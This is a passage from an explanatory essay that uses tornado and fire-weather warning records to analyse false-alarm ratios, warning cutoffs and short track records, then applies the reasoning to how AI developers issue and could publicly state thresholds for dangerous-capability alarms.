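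After 2011, both the hit rate and the false-alarm ratio fell, as the model predicts if forecasters raised their cutoff and their skill stayed the same. Brooks and Correia link the fall to calls for fewer false alarms after the tornadoes of spring 2011, especially the one that struck Joplin, Missouri. Forecasters faced no such pressure over severe thunderstorm warnings, and the record of those warnings hardly changed in 2012.

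Brooks and Correia don't calculate the cutoff, but it can be calculated from their model. From 2008 to 2011, forecasters warned of about 66% of tornadoes in advance, with a false-alarm ratio near 0.75. From 2013 to 2016, they warned of about 51%, and the table uses a false-alarm ratio of 0.70 for that period.

| Assumed share of doubtful storms that produce a tornado | Implied cutoff, 2008–2011 | Implied cutoff, 2013–2016 |
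|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

The middle row, which uses Brooks and Correia's own assumption, implies that forecasters went from accepting about seven false alarms for each extra tornado they warned of to accepting about five. Which ratio is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and Brooks and Correia know of no work that estimates this.

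The first column is the weak point, because nobody records how many storms forecasters considered and let pass. Glahn (2005), a National Weather Service scientist, raised this problem with Brooks's earlier study and asked how sensitive the results were to the assumed share. The cutoff rises in every row, so the assumption affects its level but not the direction of the change. Glahn also asked whether the share might have changed as difficult cases became easy. If it had fallen from 0.20 to 0.10 between the two periods, the implied cutoff would have gone from 0.19 to 0.17, and the apparent increase in caution about false alarms would disappear. The steady record for thunderstorms makes such a fall less likely but doesn't rule it out.

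The false-alarm ratio for US tornado warnings is now 0.69, according to Wolff and colleagues. The Northern Tornadoes Project's *2025 Tornado Warning Performance Assessment* (2025) reports a ratio of 0.81 for Canada in 2023 and 2024. Canadian forecasters also warned of only 36% of tornadoes, even counting warnings issued up to ten minutes after the tornado began. Under Brooks and Correia's assumptions, these figures imply a cutoff of about 0.14, within the American range, so the ratios differ mainly because Canadian forecasters are less able to tell dangerous storms from harmless ones. Canada has many weak, brief tornadoes that rarely show up on radar, which puts its forecasters closer to the limited warner than to the worried one.

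### Tests that separate the readings

When sheltering becomes half as expensive, the persuader doubles its alarms, which raises its false-alarm ratio to 87.5%. The worried and limited warners in the table sound the same alarms as before. A well-meaning warner with finer instruments would also sound more alarms, so the size of the increase matters. In the forecast example, when the audience's threshold drops from 0.75 to 0.60, an honest warner lowers its cutoff by 0.15 and a persuader by 0.30.

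If an AI developer raised alarms more often when safeguards got cheaper, even though the evidence was no stronger, that would suggest it had been holding back alarms because of its own costs.

A persuader with perfect instruments never misses a hazard, and one with imperfect instruments lowers its alarm threshold until people are barely willing to respond. The National Weather Service misses far too many tornadoes to fit this pattern. Sheltering for half an hour is a small burden, so a service that wanted only to get people into their basements could probably warn much more often. Such a service also wouldn't have cut back on warnings in 2012 unless it thought people were about to stop listening.

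The instruments could probably also support better warnings. Holiday, Baldwin and colleagues, in *Possible Influences on National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, cite a study of warnings from 2016 to 2018 in which a simple rule, based on rotation speed and one measure of the storm's surroundings, would have caught 68% of tornadoes with a false-alarm ratio of 0.63. Forecasters caught a smaller share and had a higher false-alarm ratio, although a rule tested on past storms may do worse on new ones. Holiday and colleagues also note that forecasters differ in their thresholds, so a national record combines many thresholds and may not describe any one of them.

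When crossing a threshold would seriously hurt the warner, its estimates may cluster just below that threshold. If nobody is adjusting the estimates, those close to the threshold should fall on either side about equally often, and nine or more out of ten would land below it by chance only about 1% of the time. A single estimate can't establish a pattern, including the 1.97 that METR calculated from Anthropic's private data, just under the company's threshold of 2.

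Official targets can produce the same effect. The US government's limit for the false-alarm ratio of tornado warnings is 0.71, just above the recent figure. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025) found in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* that the service had met this target in nine of the previous twelve years but had not met its hit-rate target of 0.72 since 2011. A service that cared about both targets equally would probably have accepted more false alarms to get closer to its hit-rate target.

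Australia's weather bureau has annual targets for fire weather warnings: a hit rate of at least 0.7 and a false-alarm ratio of at most 0.4. Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths, who work at the bureau, calculate in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts based on fixed risk measures* (2021) that a forecaster trying to meet both might start the year by warning at a probability of about 0.3. If the hit rate were safely above target near the end of the year but the false-alarm ratio were too high, the best strategy would be to warn only when a fire-weather event was almost certain. The cutoff would then depend on progress toward the targets, not on how serious the forecaster considers a missed fire. They propose instead that a service fix the relative weight of the two errors in advance. If a miss counts as 0.7 and a false alarm as 0.3, forecasters should warn whenever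 the probability exceeds 0.3, all year round.

The most direct test is to pick past alarms at random and check what probability the warner's own staff privately gave at the time. The persuader's staff would have given zero for 300 of its 400 alarms. The worried warner's would have given 7.5% for 240 of its 360, and the limited warner's 25% for every one. An outsider would need access to the warner's files, and a warner who expects the check may start to shade its private notes as well.

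### How little a short record says

Suppose a new warner has sounded five alarms and nothing has followed any of them. The accuracy of its alarms, a, is the share that will come true in the long run. If every value of a from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely at the start, the chance that a is below some value x is now

1 − (1 − x)^6.

If the town starts with a uniform prior over the share of the warner's alarms that are right, then after five false alarms in a row there is a 95% chance that the share is below 39%. The alarms could therefore still be right more than a third of the time. There is an 18% chance that they are right at least a quarter of the time, which is often enough for the town to obey them.

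Someone who expected about one alarm in ten to come true, and thought high accuracy very unlikely, could put the upper limit at about 0.19 after the same five alarms. With so few alarms, most of the difference between the two people's limits comes from what they believed beforehand.

People with low action thresholds need a much longer record before they can dismiss a warner. The table shows how many false alarms in a row someone with no initial view about accuracy must see to be 95% sure that the alarms aren't worth obeying.

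| Action threshold | Consecutive false alarms needed |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 58 |
| 0.01 | 298 |

For a catastrophe that justifies precautions at a probability of 0.01, a lifetime of false alarms might not be enough to show that a warner is unreliable. This protects honest warners about rare disasters from hasty dismissal, but also protects bad ones, because nobody could identify them from any realistic record.

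### Warnings about AI

Warnings about AI have an even thinner record, because most have neither come true nor proved false. Suppose a developer has sounded ten alarms, of which one proved correct, two proved false and seven remain open. Its final false-alarm ratio could be anything from 20% to 90%. Counting only the three settled cases gives 67%, but they aren't a fair sample, because warnings about small, immediate harms are settled sooner than warnings about large ones several years away.

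Safeguards that work make a developer's record of alarms look worse. If 25% of its alarms are correct and its safeguards prevent the harm in four-fifths of those cases, outsiders will see harm after only 5% of alarms. They may conclude that the other 95% were false and that the safeguards were unnecessary.

Lieli and Stinchcombe's upper limit doesn't depend on how individual alarms turn out, but it does require the share of models that are truly dangerous, which nobody knows. Readers can use their own estimate. If a developer says it can't rule out a dangerous ability in 60% of new models, and its probabilities are sound, a reader who thinks 6% of new models have the ability can infer that the developer's cutoff is at most 0.10. A reader who thinks 30% have it can infer only that the cutoff is at most 0.50. People who disagree about the danger will therefore disagree about how cautious the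 developer is being, even if they agree about everything it has said.

A stated numerical cutoff avoids this problem. If a developer announced that it treats a model as dangerous whenever it puts the probability at 0.05 or more, everyone would know how it weighs a miss against a false alarm, and that an alarm means at least 0.05 and silence means less. The precautionary safeguards that developers introduced in 2025 suggest a low cutoff, but only for measures that placed little burden on them, and the developers gave no figure.

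A stated cutoff is also much easier to test than an alarm's accuracy. If the developer privately rated a single model at 0.20 and publicly cleared it, that would show the developer had broken its rule, whatever happened afterwards.

Tornado emergencies show why that test needs evidence from the time of the decision. Training guidance suggests that forecasters consider declaring one when a storm's rotation reaches 70 knots, an index of its surroundings reaches 6, and a tornado has been confirmed. Wolff and colleagues checked the two numerical thresholds against archived radar and weather data. Rotation had reached 70 knots in 62% of cases, and only a handful of emergencies met both thresholds. The comparison is a little unfair, since the guidance is optional and was last revised in December 2022, near the end of the period. Still, a reader who took the published criteria as the forecasters'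 real rule would have been wrong about most emergencies, although a tornado followed nearly all of them.

Outsiders can't look up an archive of an AI company's probabilities. A developer could build a partial record by publishing forecasts about questions that will soon be settled, such as whether outside testers will get past its new filters within three months, or whether its next model will reach an alert threshold. Fifty such forecasts would show whether events it rates at 20% happen about a fifth of the time. They wouldn't reveal its cutoff for sounding an alarm, and a developer could be well calibrated on these questions and still be badly wrong about the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened.
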